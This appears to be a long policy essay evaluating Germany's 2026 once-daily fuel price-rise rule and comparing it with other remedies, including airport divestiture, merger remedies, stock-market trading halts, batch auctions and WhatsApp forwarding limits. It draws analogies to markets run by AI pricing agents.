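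### How a limit on price rises could lower or raise prices

Since 1 April 2026, German fuel stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but can cut them at any time. Before that, they changed prices more than 20 times a day, in seven or eight waves. The government wanted prices to be easier for drivers to follow, with fewer short spikes. A driver who sees a price on an app at 3 p.m. now knows it will not have gone up by the time they reach the station. If more drivers compare prices as a result, a station gains more by charging less.

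The rule does less to disrupt tacit collusion than it may seem. In theory, high prices are harder to sustain when rivals respond slowly to an undercut, but a German station can still match a rival's cut within minutes. It cannot raise its price again until the next noon, which makes it more reluctant to cut first but also makes retaliation more expensive for the rival. Noon also gives all stations an obvious moment to raise prices together.

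Even a station with no rivals has a reason to start high, as Denter (2026) shows in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*. Suppose a litre costs the station €1.50, and the most profitable price is €1.60 when demand is weak and €1.70 when it is strong. Demand is weak at noon, with an even chance of becoming strong later. Without the rule, the station would charge €1.60 and wait. Under the rule, €1.60 at noon would rule out €1.70 later, so the station compromises:

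*p* = (*p*ₗ + *g* × *p*ₕ)/(1 + *g*)

Here *p*ₗ and *p*ₕ are the best prices for weak and strong demand, and *g* is the probability of strong demand later. The formula gives €1.63. The average price over the day stays the same, because the station has to keep charging €1.63 if demand picks up. Drivers are better off overall, since they pay less when they most want fuel.

In Denter's model, the average price rises only when strong demand is both likely and much stronger than weak demand. The station then charges the higher price from noon and sells nothing until demand recovers. German stations kept selling fuel in the afternoon, so the model explains the high noon price better than it explains a higher average price.

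A model with two competing stations predicts a small benefit. In *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, Siemroth (2026) assumes that some drivers compare prices and others, such as commuters, buy wherever they are. Each station's price is:

*p* = *c* + *τ*/*λ*

Here *c* is the cost of a litre, *τ* measures how costly it is for drivers to go to the other station, and *λ* is the share of drivers who compare prices. In February 2026, petrol averaged 187.9 cents at 7 a.m. and 178.1 cents at 7 p.m. With a cost of 150 cents, this implies that everyone compares prices in the evening but only 74% do in the morning. If a station had to charge the same price at both times, and traffic were equal, the formula would give 182.3 cents. The average of the two prices is 183.0, so drivers would save less than a cent a litre. Siemroth calculated that 11 a.m. would be the best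 time to allow price rises, which is close to what the government chose.

Neither model includes tacit collusion or software that learns. A cruder forecast better predicted how prices changed over the day. Richter's *Prognose der Auswirkungen der geplanten 12h-Spritpreis-Regel* (2026), published on the price website benzinpreis.de on 12 March, predicted that prices would be lower in the morning, jump by about 31.5 cents at noon and stay higher in the afternoon. It got the direction right, but the predicted jump was much too large.

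### Petrol margins after 1 April

The first evaluation came from ZEW Mannheim and the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE), two economic research institutes. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, used prices from about 15,000 stations for two weeks before the rule and two weeks after. They subtracted taxes and the wholesale price in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp region from each pump price, which leaves the retail margin. They then fitted this equation to station *i*'s margin on day *t*:

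*m*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *β*₁*After*ₜ + *β*₂*t* + *β*₃(*After*ₜ × *t*) + weekday and holiday effects

*α*ᵢ is the station's usual margin, and *After*ₜ is 0 before 1 April and 1 from then on. *β*₂ captures a trend already under way, and *β*₃ captures any change in that trend. *β*₁ is the jump on 1 April, which the researchers attribute to the rule.

For petrol, the estimated jump in the margin was between 5.7 and 6.4 cents a litre, depending on which weekday and holiday effects the model included. Value-added tax comes on top, so a 6-cent rise in the margin adds about 7 cents at the pump, or roughly €3.50 for a 50-litre tank. The diesel estimate was 2.3 cents in the fullest version of the model and not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 cents to a rise of about 7, so they do not show that diesel drivers avoided an increase.

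A second study, *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy*, used a statistical model to estimate what prices would have been without the rule. It found that the rule raised petrol prices by nearly 5 cents and had no discernible effect on diesel. If the 5 cents include value-added tax, as pump prices do, the margin rose by about 4 cents. The studies' agreement is only moderately reassuring because both examine the same weeks of the same oil crisis.

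### Whether the oil shock explains the rise

The rule began a month after the start of the Iran war, which had sharply raised fuel prices. It applied to every station in Germany at once, so Jung and colleagues had no unaffected German stations for comparison. They had to assume that, without the rule, margins would have continued as they were.

That assumption may be wrong. Schildknecht says in ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* (2026) that petrol prices had responded to the war more slowly than diesel prices. Stations may therefore have been about to raise petrol margins anyway. Pump prices also tend to follow oil prices up quickly and down slowly, which widens margins when oil gets cheaper.

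The timing suggests the rule was the cause, however. Petrol margins had stayed within about 2 cents of their 31 March level for two weeks. They rose immediately on 1 April, peaked about 8 cents above that level within the first week, then settled slightly less than 6 cents above it. A delayed response to the war would probably have been more gradual. The peak is less reliable because the wholesale market was closed on Good Friday and Easter Monday, so the researchers had to estimate wholesale prices for those days from crude oil.

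Other countries could serve as a comparison group. The fuel industry association en2x commissioned Frontier Economics (2026) to compare Germany with its neighbours and with Spain and Italy. According to en2x's *Tankstellenpreise in Deutschland im europäischen Vergleich* (2026), German prices had not risen systematically more during the crisis than prices elsewhere, including in countries that intervened in pricing. The association takes this as a sign that such interventions bring customers no visible benefit. But the comparison covers the whole crisis and was not designed to isolate the effect of the noon rule. Differences between countries could easily hide an effect of a few cents.

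### Who paid more

The rule changed the time of day when fuel is cheapest. Prices are now lowest between about 7 a.m. and noon, and highest between noon and 4 p.m. Margins at 7 a.m. rose by about 5 cents less than margins at midnight, and margins at noon rose by about 4 cents more than those at midnight. In Denter's Berlin data, the average petrol price in the two weeks after the rule began was higher than before in every hour of the day, including the morning, although crude oil was about a cent cheaper.

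All these figures describe stations' posted prices. Hourly sales are not public, so nobody can calculate what drivers paid. If many drivers switched to filling up before noon, the average driver lost less than 7 cents a litre. A driver who had to refuel on a long afternoon journey lost more.

Small chains and independent stations raised petrol margins most, by 6.5 to 7.0 cents. Jung and colleagues suggest that large chains raised theirs less because they fear the competition authority. But the large chains' increase was only about 0.8 cents smaller, so margins rose at all these types of station. The increase was larger in southern Germany than in the west, by 1.2 cents for petrol and 2.4 cents for diesel. The paper's introduction describes the effect in eastern Germany as weaker or absent, but its estimates show a larger petrol increase there than in the west.

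Despite their higher margins, just over two-thirds of the independent stations surveyed by their trade association wanted to abolish the rule completely, according to Express' *Wirkt preistreibend*. Many reported trouble applying it, and a higher margin per litre does not guarantee a higher profit if customers go elsewhere or buy less.

That trouble shows up in the official price data. The consumer service Mehr-Tanken found that between 1 April and 11 May, 2,995 of 15,240 stations had raised prices outside the permitted time, according to dpa's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026). The analysis ignored changes between 11:30 a.m. and 12:30 p.m. to allow for late reporting. The independent stations' association blamed a badly designed law and slow connections between tills, pumps and price boards.

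The roughly 17,000 forbidden increases amount to about one for every 37 days a station was open, which is too few to explain why margins rose across the country. Stations that break the rule face fines of up to €100,000, according to tuenews (2026). An inspector would have to distinguish deliberate breaches from those caused by a slow till.

### What later reports add

By June, stations were changing prices only six or seven times a day, according to the federal government's first assessment. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* summarised the result as steadier prices that were probably no lower.

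dpa's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules* reports that the motoring association ADAC found record differences between the day's highest and lowest prices, at 14.6 cents for E10 petrol and 18.4 cents for diesel. Prices now change less often but by larger amounts. The petrol record is a modest increase, since the gap was already about 13 cents in January.

None of these reports shows whether the higher margins lasted. In September the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, took up a proposal from Schleswig-Holstein on the rule's future (dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026)). By then, the hoped-for lower prices had not materialized, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026).

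### The older rules in Austria and Western Australia

Germany copied its fuel-price timing rule from Austria, where some studies found that prices fell. *Ölpreisschock und Kraftstoffpreise* (Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2026) reviews that evidence and the record of a stricter rule in Western Australia.

| Rule | What stations may do | Findings on price levels |
|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, 2001 | Set one price a day, fixed for 24 hours | Fell at first, then the effect disappeared |
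| Austria, 2009 | Raise prices once a day, at midnight | One study found a fall that faded, another no significant change |
| Austria, 2011 | Raise prices once a day, at noon | A fall, but a new price website began at about the same time |
| Germany, 2026 | Raise prices once a day, at noon | Petrol margins up about 6 cents in two weeks, diesel unclear |

The Austrian studies had a comparison that the German evaluation lacked. Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of untreated markets chosen so that its prices tracked Austria's before the rule. They estimated the rule's effect from the gap that opened afterwards and found lower prices, especially for petrol. Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter found no significant effect of the 2009 rule but lower prices after the 2011 revision.

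Austria's 2011 revision came with a website that lists the ten stations nearest to a driver but shows prices only for the cheapest five. A station has to be among those five to attract customers through the site, much as sellers compete for display on an online marketplace. Germany publishes every station's price. This difference alone could explain why similar timing rules were followed by lower prices in Austria and higher margins in Germany, so nobody can tell how much of Austria's price drop came from the timing rule.

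Laboratory evidence was less favourable from the start. Denter cites a 2012 experiment by Haucap and Müller in which the Austrian rule tended to raise prices and profits. Haucap also co-wrote the German evaluation, which reached a similar conclusion about real stations.

Western Australia's rule comes closest to the remedy implied by the theory of tacit collusion, because a rival cannot answer a price cut until the next day. Wang's 2009 study of price cycles before and under the rule found that the rule disrupted coordination for a while, but sellers then learned to coordinate again. A one-day delay may be too short, since in theory a freeze of years could be needed to stop two patient sellers from coordinating.

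The studies also cover different lengths of time. An effect that fades, as in Western Australia, looks strong in the first weeks. The German evaluation covers only two weeks of the rule, so the 6-cent effect it found could shrink as stations start competing under the new conditions, or grow as their software adapts. The earlier German margin increase appeared only about a year after competing stations had adopted pricing software, so an immediate jump on 1 April is more likely to reflect people changing the software's settings than the software learning by itself. Jung and colleagues did not compare stations with and without such software, so their result cannot show whether algorithms made the rule backfire.

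None of these rules prevents the cost of oil from rising. In March 2026 Austria, which already had a timing rule, moved to let its government limit fuel margins in a crisis, for instance when pre-tax prices have risen by more than 30% in two months (Parlament Österreich's *Maßnahmen zur Dämpfung der Treibstoffpreise* (2026)).

### Rent-software bans without a measured effect

The bans in San Francisco and Philadelphia took effect in late 2024, and those in San Diego and Seattle followed in 2025. New York's state law, now partly blocked, took effect on 15 December 2025, and Minneapolis' ban followed in March 2026. No published study appears to have compared rents under any of these bans with rents in similar places without one.

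Without such a comparison, a rise or fall in rents after a ban is very weak evidence of the ban's effect. Suppose rents rise by 8% in the year after a city's ban. If they rose by 11% in similar cities without a ban, the ban may have helped tenants. If they rose by 5% in those cities, the ban may have hurt tenants, or the city may have banned the software because its rents were already climbing faster.

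The likely effect is also small compared with ordinary changes in rents. If a quarter of a city's apartments are priced with the software, Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month averages out to about $6 across all the city's apartments. One new employer could change rents by more than that. A ban's effect would also appear slowly, because most tenants get a new rent only when their lease ends.

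Untreated cities are also becoming harder to find. The federal settlement with RealPage applies across the country, so landlords in cities without a ban have also had to change how they set rents. A study could find no difference between cities with and without bans even if the limits on data had lowered rents in both.

A better study would compare buildings that used the software with buildings that did not, before and after a ban, and make the same comparison in cities without a ban. Because the bans started on different dates, their effects would be easier to separate from national changes. The study would measure occupancy as well as rents, since rents should fall and occupancy should rise if a ban ends coordination. A recession could hide this effect, because the software's users tend to cut rents sooner than other landlords during one.

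### Testing a timing rule before and after it starts

A timing rule changes which prices are most profitable, and sellers adjust to it whether people or programs set their prices. Germany left itself little time to study how sellers would adjust to its rule. Rengier and Preetz (2026) note in *Tackling High Fuel Prices* that parliament passed the law in a two-week expedited procedure. The laboratory experiment on the Austrian rule was 14 years old by then, and Siemroth's model appeared two weeks before the German rule began.

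A regulator could run the pricing software that sellers use in a simulated market, with and without the proposed rule. This would be cheap and could expose an obvious failure, such as a large price jump at noon. It would not reliably estimate the price level, because small changes in the set-up can alter how much the simulated sellers collude.

Starting the rule in some states first would have been more informative. If petrol margins had risen by 6 cents in Bavaria and stayed the same in Hesse, the oil shock could not easily have explained the difference. The government could also have allowed price rises at 11 a.m. in some states and at noon in others. Stations near the borders would have complicated the comparison, and delaying help for some drivers during a crisis would have been unpopular. But the rule may have raised prices, so drivers in the states that waited might have paid less.

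The German government also plans to introduce a fuel-price cap by January 2027. After officials published the formula in November, the research institute RWI calculated that the cap would have saved the average driver between €2 and a little over €5 a year in 2025 and 2026 (*Geplanter Spritpreisdeckel würde vor allem tägliche Preisspitzen begrenzen*, 2026). This is a reason not to expect much from the cap, but the calculation uses prices that stations set without one, and a cap could change how they set prices. Breiderhoff and Dewenter cite evidence from other countries that sellers can treat a cap as a common target, which makes tacit collusion easier.

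The draft law would apply the cap for at most three months, and only when German fuel prices have risen much faster than the EU average for three weeks (Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's coalition in disagreement over planned fuel price cap* (2026)). The law behind the noon rule requires an evaluation after one year. An expiry date protects better against a rule that backfires, because the government must justify keeping the rule, whereas an unfavourable evaluation changes nothing until somebody acts on it. One evaluation may also come too early, since sellers in Western Australia needed time to find ways around the rule.

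## The record of divestiture, trading halts and forwarding limits

Other industries have used structural remedies for longer, so some have had time to succeed or fail. Forcing a British company to sell three airports was probably good for passengers, but it took six years. Automatic halts on stock exchanges have ended some crashes and may have hastened others. WhatsApp's limits on forwarding slowed the spread of messages, but nobody has established that they reduced the violence that prompted them.

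### How Britain broke up an airport company

A UK market investigation can lead to remedies without a finding that anyone broke the law. It begins when a regulator suspects that something about a market restricts competition and refers the market for a full inquiry. The investigators then decide whether any feature of the market, such as one company's share, customers' habits or a government rule, has an "adverse effect on competition". If they find such an effect, they must decide whether to act and, if so, take action, as the Competition Appeal Tribunal (2012) explained in a judgment on the airports case. Remedies range from advice to ministers, through rules on how companies behave, to the forced sale of part of a business.

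BAA owned seven UK airports, including Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted. They served 62% of the country's passengers and had 81% of London's runway capacity. BAA held that position because the government had privatised the airports as one company in 1987, not because of any misconduct. A regulator referred the market to the Competition Commission in March 2007, and two years later the Commission ordered BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and either Edinburgh or Glasgow. BAA sold Gatwick in 2009, Edinburgh in 2012 and Stansted in 2013. The last two sales took so long partly because BAA went to court. BAA (2011) objected that the Commission's reasoning was out of date because a new government had ruled out new runways in the South East.

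The Commission's successor, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), evaluated the sales in 2016. Its consultants used other UK airports to estimate how many passengers the three airports would have had under BAA. After allowing for long-term trends and lasting differences between airports, they found that passenger numbers at the sold airports had grown by 9–12% more than elsewhere. That came to 25–34 million extra journeys by 2015, which the UK government's *BAA airports* (2016) values at £295 million. The sales had cost BAA £95 million, mostly for separate computer systems and advisers.

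The passenger figures are more reliable than the £295 million, or roughly £10 per extra journey. That value comes from general estimates of what better connections and cheaper travel are worth to passengers, not from fares at these airports. The comparison group also included Heathrow and Glasgow, which competed with the airports that BAA sold. If the sold airports had merely taken passengers from those two, leaving them out should have lowered the estimate. Instead, it raised the estimate to as much as 15%, so Heathrow and Glasgow had probably improved too.

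Other things changed at the same time, including airport regulation in 2014. Four of the 28 organisations interviewed doubted that the sales had increased competition, but most of the others described changes they thought BAA would never have made. Ryanair, for instance, said it would probably not have got its ten-year deal at Stansted from BAA. At Aberdeen, where the Commission had only required BAA to report figures and consult airlines, the evaluation found no clear financial trend. Aberdeen is too isolated for its airport to face much competition whoever owns it, so this is not a fair comparison of these requirements with a forced sale.

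BAA was partly right about runways. The Commission had expected up to two new ones around London, but the government had approved none by 2016. An airline cannot credibly threaten to leave one airport if the others are full. A dominant AI provider's customers could face the same problem if smaller providers lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

An airport is also easier to sell than most of what an AI provider owns, because it comes with its own runway, staff and customers. A model is easier to divide in one respect, because two successor companies could each keep a full copy. But both companies would then make the same mistakes until they had trained different replacements. When RealPage bought its main rival, ownership became more concentrated, but the two pricing programs stayed separate. Copying a model into two companies would divide ownership but leave both using the same model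 at first.

The delay is a more serious obstacle. Six years passed between the referral and the last sale, and an AI provider could replace its model a dozen times in that time. The UK government wants a faster process and put a Competition Reform Bill in its legislative programme in May 2026 (Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* (2026) sets out the plans). Bird & Bird's *UK Government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime* (2026) says that the present procedure can take more than three years and the government's proposed replacement would take 18 to 24 months. According to JD Supra's *UK Government Launches Consultation Overhauling the CMA’s Competition Regime*, the CMA would also get stronger powers to investigate algorithms, and future remedies would need a review at least every ten years. A remedy written for today's pricing agents would need one much sooner than that,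 though ten years might suit an airport.

### Germany's power to act without a culprit

Germany gave its competition authority, the Federal Cartel Office, a similar power in 2023 through section 32f of its competition act. The Office first studies an industry. Under the 2023 version, it then had to issue a separate decision that competition was malfunctioning seriously and persistently before it could impose remedies, such as access to data or the organisational separation of business units. It could impose these only on companies that had contributed significantly to the problem. As a last resort, it could order a forced sale by dominant companies and a few very large digital ones.

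The Office did not have to show that the company had broken any law, but it did have to show that the company's conduct mattered. Jeromin (2026) objects in *Fuel Markets in Crisis* that problems in concentrated markets often cannot be attributed to any one company's conduct, so the requirement defeated the purpose of the power. The law that introduced the noon rule for petrol stations removed this requirement in 2026 and merged the two decisions into one. The draft that Jeromin translated still let the Office act only where its ordinary powers would probably be insufficient. Rengier and Preetz, writing after the vote, say that the final law dropped this condition too.

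Of these laws, this one comes closest to fitting the case of the two shops. The Office could set a rule for every seller in a market without deciding which agent had kept prices high. But the power has barely been used. The Office opened its first case, against fuel wholesalers and refineries, in 2025. By April 2026 the case had stalled because companies were challenging the Office's requests for information in court. Rengier and Preetz, who advised a major oil company while parliament was considering the law, also expect constitutional and EU principles of fault and proportionality to limit how far the Office can go. That reading would benefit the company they advised, but a court might well agree with it.

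### Selling assets or promising to behave

Merger control provides many more cases. Merging is not an offence, so a competition authority intervenes on the basis of predicted harm. It may require a divestiture, in which the companies sell part of the combined business. Or it may let them keep everything in return for promises, such as supplying rivals on fair terms.

In *Merger Remedies*, the economist John Kwoka (2016) gives a reason to prefer divestiture. The buyer of a divested business has its own reasons to compete, so the authority can leave it alone. A company that has promised to help its rivals must keep acting against its own interests, so it will look for ways around the promise, and it knows far more about its business than the authority does.

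The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC 2017) reviewed the merger remedies it had imposed between 2006 and 2012, counting a remedy as a success if competition stayed at its previous level or soon returned to it. Every divestiture of an ongoing business succeeded, as did about 70% of divestitures of selected assets, such as one product line or factory. But the FTC was evaluating its own decisions, and it relied mainly on interviews and sales figures rather than prices. The limited use of prices matters because a divested business can keep its customers and still charge them more than it would have without the merger.

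Kwoka collected studies that compared prices after a merger with prices of similar products that the merger did not affect. On average, prices rose by 7.1% after mergers where the authorities had required a divestiture and by 16.0% after those where they had accepted promises about conduct. The average for all the mergers was 7.2%, so by these figures even divestitures did not work very well.

Vita (2018), in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, points out that the two averages come from only six mergers with divestitures and four with conduct remedies. Kwoka later conceded that three of these cases did not belong in the sample. Removing one of them lowered the figure for divestitures from 7.0% to 5.6%. Kwoka also gave imprecise estimates as much weight as precise ones and reported no margin of error, so the gap between 7% and 16% could be chance. Vita was an FTC economist defending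 the FTC's record, but these are ordinary statistical objections, and Kwoka's reply does not resolve them. Simons (2020), who then chaired the FTC, called Kwoka's study an important contribution with limits.

The two kinds of remedy are also hard to compare because authorities tend to accept promises when a sale is impractical, as with two airlines whose networks overlap on only a few routes. Prices might have risen more after those mergers whatever the authorities had done. A European study that used Kwoka's method on 27 mergers found that prices rose by 0.6% where the authorities had imposed a remedy and by 5.1% where they had cleared the merger without one. This result is much more favourable to remedies, but the study does not separate sales from promises.

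Evidence from EU antitrust cases is consistent with Kwoka's findings. These cases begin with an accusation that a company broke competition law, so conduct triggers even the structural remedies. A 2025 study for the European Commission, *Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies*, examined twelve cases closely and judged fewer than half of the remedies fully effective. *Fixing the fix?* (Ritz, Wünschmann and von Schreitter, 2025) reports that companies always carried out structural remedies, which generally worked, but that two-thirds of the purely behavioural remedies were partly or wholly ineffective. In one case, a company required to share technical information with rivals gave them incomplete and unusable documents, and the dispute lasted for years.

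Some of that gap may come from differences in supervision. Wolters Kluwer's *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?* reports that, among cases companies settled by offering commitments, the Commission appointed an independent monitor in every structural case but in only about half of the purely behavioural ones. Better monitoring might therefore have made some of the failed behavioural commitments work.

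Kwoka thinks conduct remedies are more likely to work for simple, standardised products whose technology does not change too fast, which is discouraging for AI. A provider that promised to treat rivals' agents fairly could keep the promise with one version of its model and break it with the next, perhaps without meaning to, so a monitor would have to test every update. A divestiture would not need such repeated checks, but a slow one could transfer a model that customers had already abandoned, and EU cases that end in a prohibition take an average of 45 months.

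### What stopped the flash crash

Measures based on timing can act much faster. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them within another 20. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account of the episode that September.

A fund manager's program began selling 75,000 stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. It sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began passing them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading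 raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although hardly any new buyers had arrived. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, a 9% rule raises sales from 900 a minute to 3,600.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover. The pause caused little disruption and worked even though no one knew what had gone wrong. But it covered only the futures. Individual shares kept trading, some at a penny and some at $100,000, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

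Five years later, British police arrested the trader Navinder Sarao at the request of US prosecutors, who said he had contributed to the crash. He had been placing large orders to sell the same futures and cancelling them before anyone could accept, which made it look as if many people wanted to sell. This practice is called spoofing. On the day of the crash his orders were worth $170–200 million, and prosecutors said they made up 20–29% of all sell orders for those futures. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

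Navinder Sarao was guilty of spoofing, but it is unclear how much of the 2010 flash crash he caused. The regulators' 2010 report does not mention him, and he switched off his program a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall. The economists Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin studied complete order records and concluded in 2017 that his spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They blamed fragile market conditions together with a large sale of futures. The futures exchange disputed the importance of that sale because it made up only about 1.3% of the day's volume. Prosecutors could still argue that fake orders had helped make the market fragile.

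Sarao seems to have been a wrongdoer whose removal would have left most of the danger in place. The program would still have sold faster as volume rose, and the high-frequency traders would still have passed contracts to one another. Prosecuting him may have deterred other spoofers, which a trading pause cannot do.

### When a halt speeds up the fall

After the crash, US exchanges adopted halts for individual shares. Since 2013 they have used price bands. For most large companies' shares, the band extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, so if that average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. The band is wider during the last 25 minutes of the trading day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes on every exchange.

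The bands prevent trades at absurd prices, but it is less clear whether they calm a market. In a 2019 study, Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath compared shares whose trading was paused with similar shares that kept trading. Pauses helped traders find a sensible price and often broke a trend, but trading afterwards was more volatile and more expensive.

Many pauses at once distorted prices on the morning of 24 August 2015. After sharp falls in China, US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Most were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and normally trade close to the value of the basket. Traders keep the two prices together by buying whichever is cheaper. When some of the shares in a basket had paused or not yet opened, traders could not tell what the basket was worth, so they stopped making these trades. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly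 fell 26%, while the index fell about 5%. Some funds also hit the upper band as they recovered, so the safeguard delayed their return to normal prices. The exchanges later changed how halted securities reopen.

Each halt followed its rule correctly, so this was another emergent harm, but this time the remedy caused it. A network of AI agents could fail the same way. If a safeguard suspended one agent for odd behaviour, the agents that relied on its output might behave oddly too and trigger their own suspensions.

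China's experience with trading halts was worse. From January 2016, its exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index had fallen 5% by early afternoon. When trading resumed, it took about six minutes to reach 7%. On 7 January, it reached 7% less than two minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The government suspended the rule that evening.

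Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had described a possible reason in 1994, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a trader needs to sell today. Selling immediately means accepting a price that is worse by *k*. Waiting brings a probability *h* that a halt will trap the trader, at a cost of *L*. Selling immediately is better if:

*h* × *L* > *k*

If the worse price costs 1% and getting trapped costs 8%, the trader sells once the chance of a halt exceeds one in eight. That sale pushes the price nearer to the limit, which raises that chance for everybody else, so more of them sell. A halt can therefore become likely because traders expect one.

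China's limits were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt everyone knew that the market could soon close for the day. The US limits for the whole market are 7%, 13% and 20%. The 7% limit triggered four halts in March 2020, and prices never fell as far as 13%. An industry group that reviewed those days found no significant magnet effect. However, the halts cannot explain the whole decline in China. The market dropped by more than a fifth during January 2016, and nearly half of that fall came after the government had suspended the rule.

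A regulator designing a circuit breaker for AI agents would have to consider what changes during the pause. In 2010, a five-second pause was long enough for buyers to return. Agents that resumed with the same instructions, model and stale data might carry on as before unless a person or a different system intervened. Agents could also learn where the limit is and act just before reaching it, perhaps more consistently than human traders do. If a halt covered only one marketplace, agents could move their business to another within seconds, which is a good reason to copy the US rule that trading in a share must pause everywhere at once.

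### Auctions and delays of a fraction of a second

Halts respond to an emergency, whereas other timing rules apply all day. Stock exchanges normally process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a dealer offers a share at $100 and news raises its value to $100.05, fast traders race to buy at $100 before the dealer can withdraw the offer. Dealers protect themselves by charging everyone slightly more, and trading firms spend heavily on speed. One company spent about $300 million on a cable to cut three milliseconds from a signal's round trip between New York and Chicago.

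Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them at a single price. In the example, the dealer would usually have time to withdraw, and traders who still wanted to buy would have to outbid one another instead of arriving first.

Budish, Matteo Aquilina and Peter O'Neill later measured what these races cost, using London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade and so show who lost each race. The largest companies' shares had about one race a minute, typically decided by five to ten millionths of a second, and the races accounted for about a fifth of trading. The researchers estimated that eliminating them would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. The estimate helps a regulator judge the size of the problem, but it does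 not test the auctions. Some European exchanges run similar auctions alongside ordinary trading. Their use grew quickly in 2018, partly because new rules had restricted private trading venues, so the growth is poor evidence that traders prefer them.

A speed bump is a smaller change that delays orders on their way to the exchange. The US exchange IEX delays them by 350 millionths of a second, using a coil of fibre-optic cable. In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of one to three thousandths of a second, but only for orders that accept an existing offer, which gave dealers time to withdraw their offers. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that dealers on Alpha gained while trading became more expensive across the market, but researchers at the Bank of Canada found no evidence that the change affected trading costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time,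 which makes the effect of the delay harder to isolate.

These measures suit problems in which the fastest agent wins at others' expense. A marketplace for AI agents could collect their offers for a minute and match them together. This would also have steadied the flow of insurance customers whose agents all rushed to one company after another, if the insurer could limit how many it accepted in each round. Auctions would not fix shared mistakes, because agents running on the same model could all submit the same bad bid in the same round. A short delay would also do little about the two shops. Their agents keep prices high because each expects the other to respond to a price cut the next day, and delaying that response by a second makes little difference.

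### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

In 2018 mobs in India killed more than 20 people after false rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. Someone may have invented each rumour, but thousands of people passed them on, many of whom believed them. The messages were encrypted, so WhatsApp could not read them to find out which were false.

WhatsApp changed the connections between users by limiting how many chats they could forward a message to at once. The company cut the limit from about 250 chats to five, in India in July 2018 and everywhere else in January 2019. In April 2020 it limited users to one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through at least five rounds of forwarding. The app counts the rounds without anyone reading the message.

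WhatsApp reported that the limit of five reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide, and that the 2020 limit reduced the number of highly forwarded messages by 70%. Outsiders cannot check either figure. The second covers a few weeks at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people's messaging habits were changing anyway. Both figures include true and false messages, so the limits may have slowed useful health advice as much as rumours. Users can also copy a message and paste it as a new one, which restarts the count.

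Philipe Melo and colleagues modelled the limits independently in 2019, using data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and a method borrowed from epidemiology. The limits delayed the spread of messages considerably but did not stop highly viral ones from reaching the whole network. A message dies out only if each person who forwards it persuades, on average, fewer than one other person to do the same. If the average is three, more than a million people forward the message in the 13th round. If a limit halves the average to 1.5, reaching a million takes 35 rounds. WhatsApp's limit also applied to chats rather than people, and a group could have 256 members, so forwarding a message once could still send it to more than 1,200 people.

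Neither the company nor the modellers measured whether fewer people believed the rumours or fewer mobs formed. A later experiment in Brazil gives some reason for doubt. Tiago Ventura and colleagues paid people to avoid images and videos on WhatsApp before the 2022 election. The participants saw fewer false rumours than a comparison group, but their beliefs were hardly more accurate. The experiment concerned political opinions, though, and delay might matter more for a rumour that sends a crowd into the street within an hour.

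The best argument for the limits is that they were easy to introduce. WhatsApp did it with a software update and did not have to identify a liar or judge what was true. A company that runs a platform for AI agents could count how many agents had relayed each message and restrict the messages relayed most. It would have to deal with agents that rewrite a message before passing it on, which would restart the count much as copying and pasting does on WhatsApp. It would also have less time to respond. On WhatsApp, 22 extra rounds of forwarding might give journalists or the police a day, but agents that read and reply in seconds could complete them in a few minutes, so only an automatic check would be fast enough. WhatsApp also controls every copy of its app, whereas agents from different companies can exchange messages through any service that accepts them.
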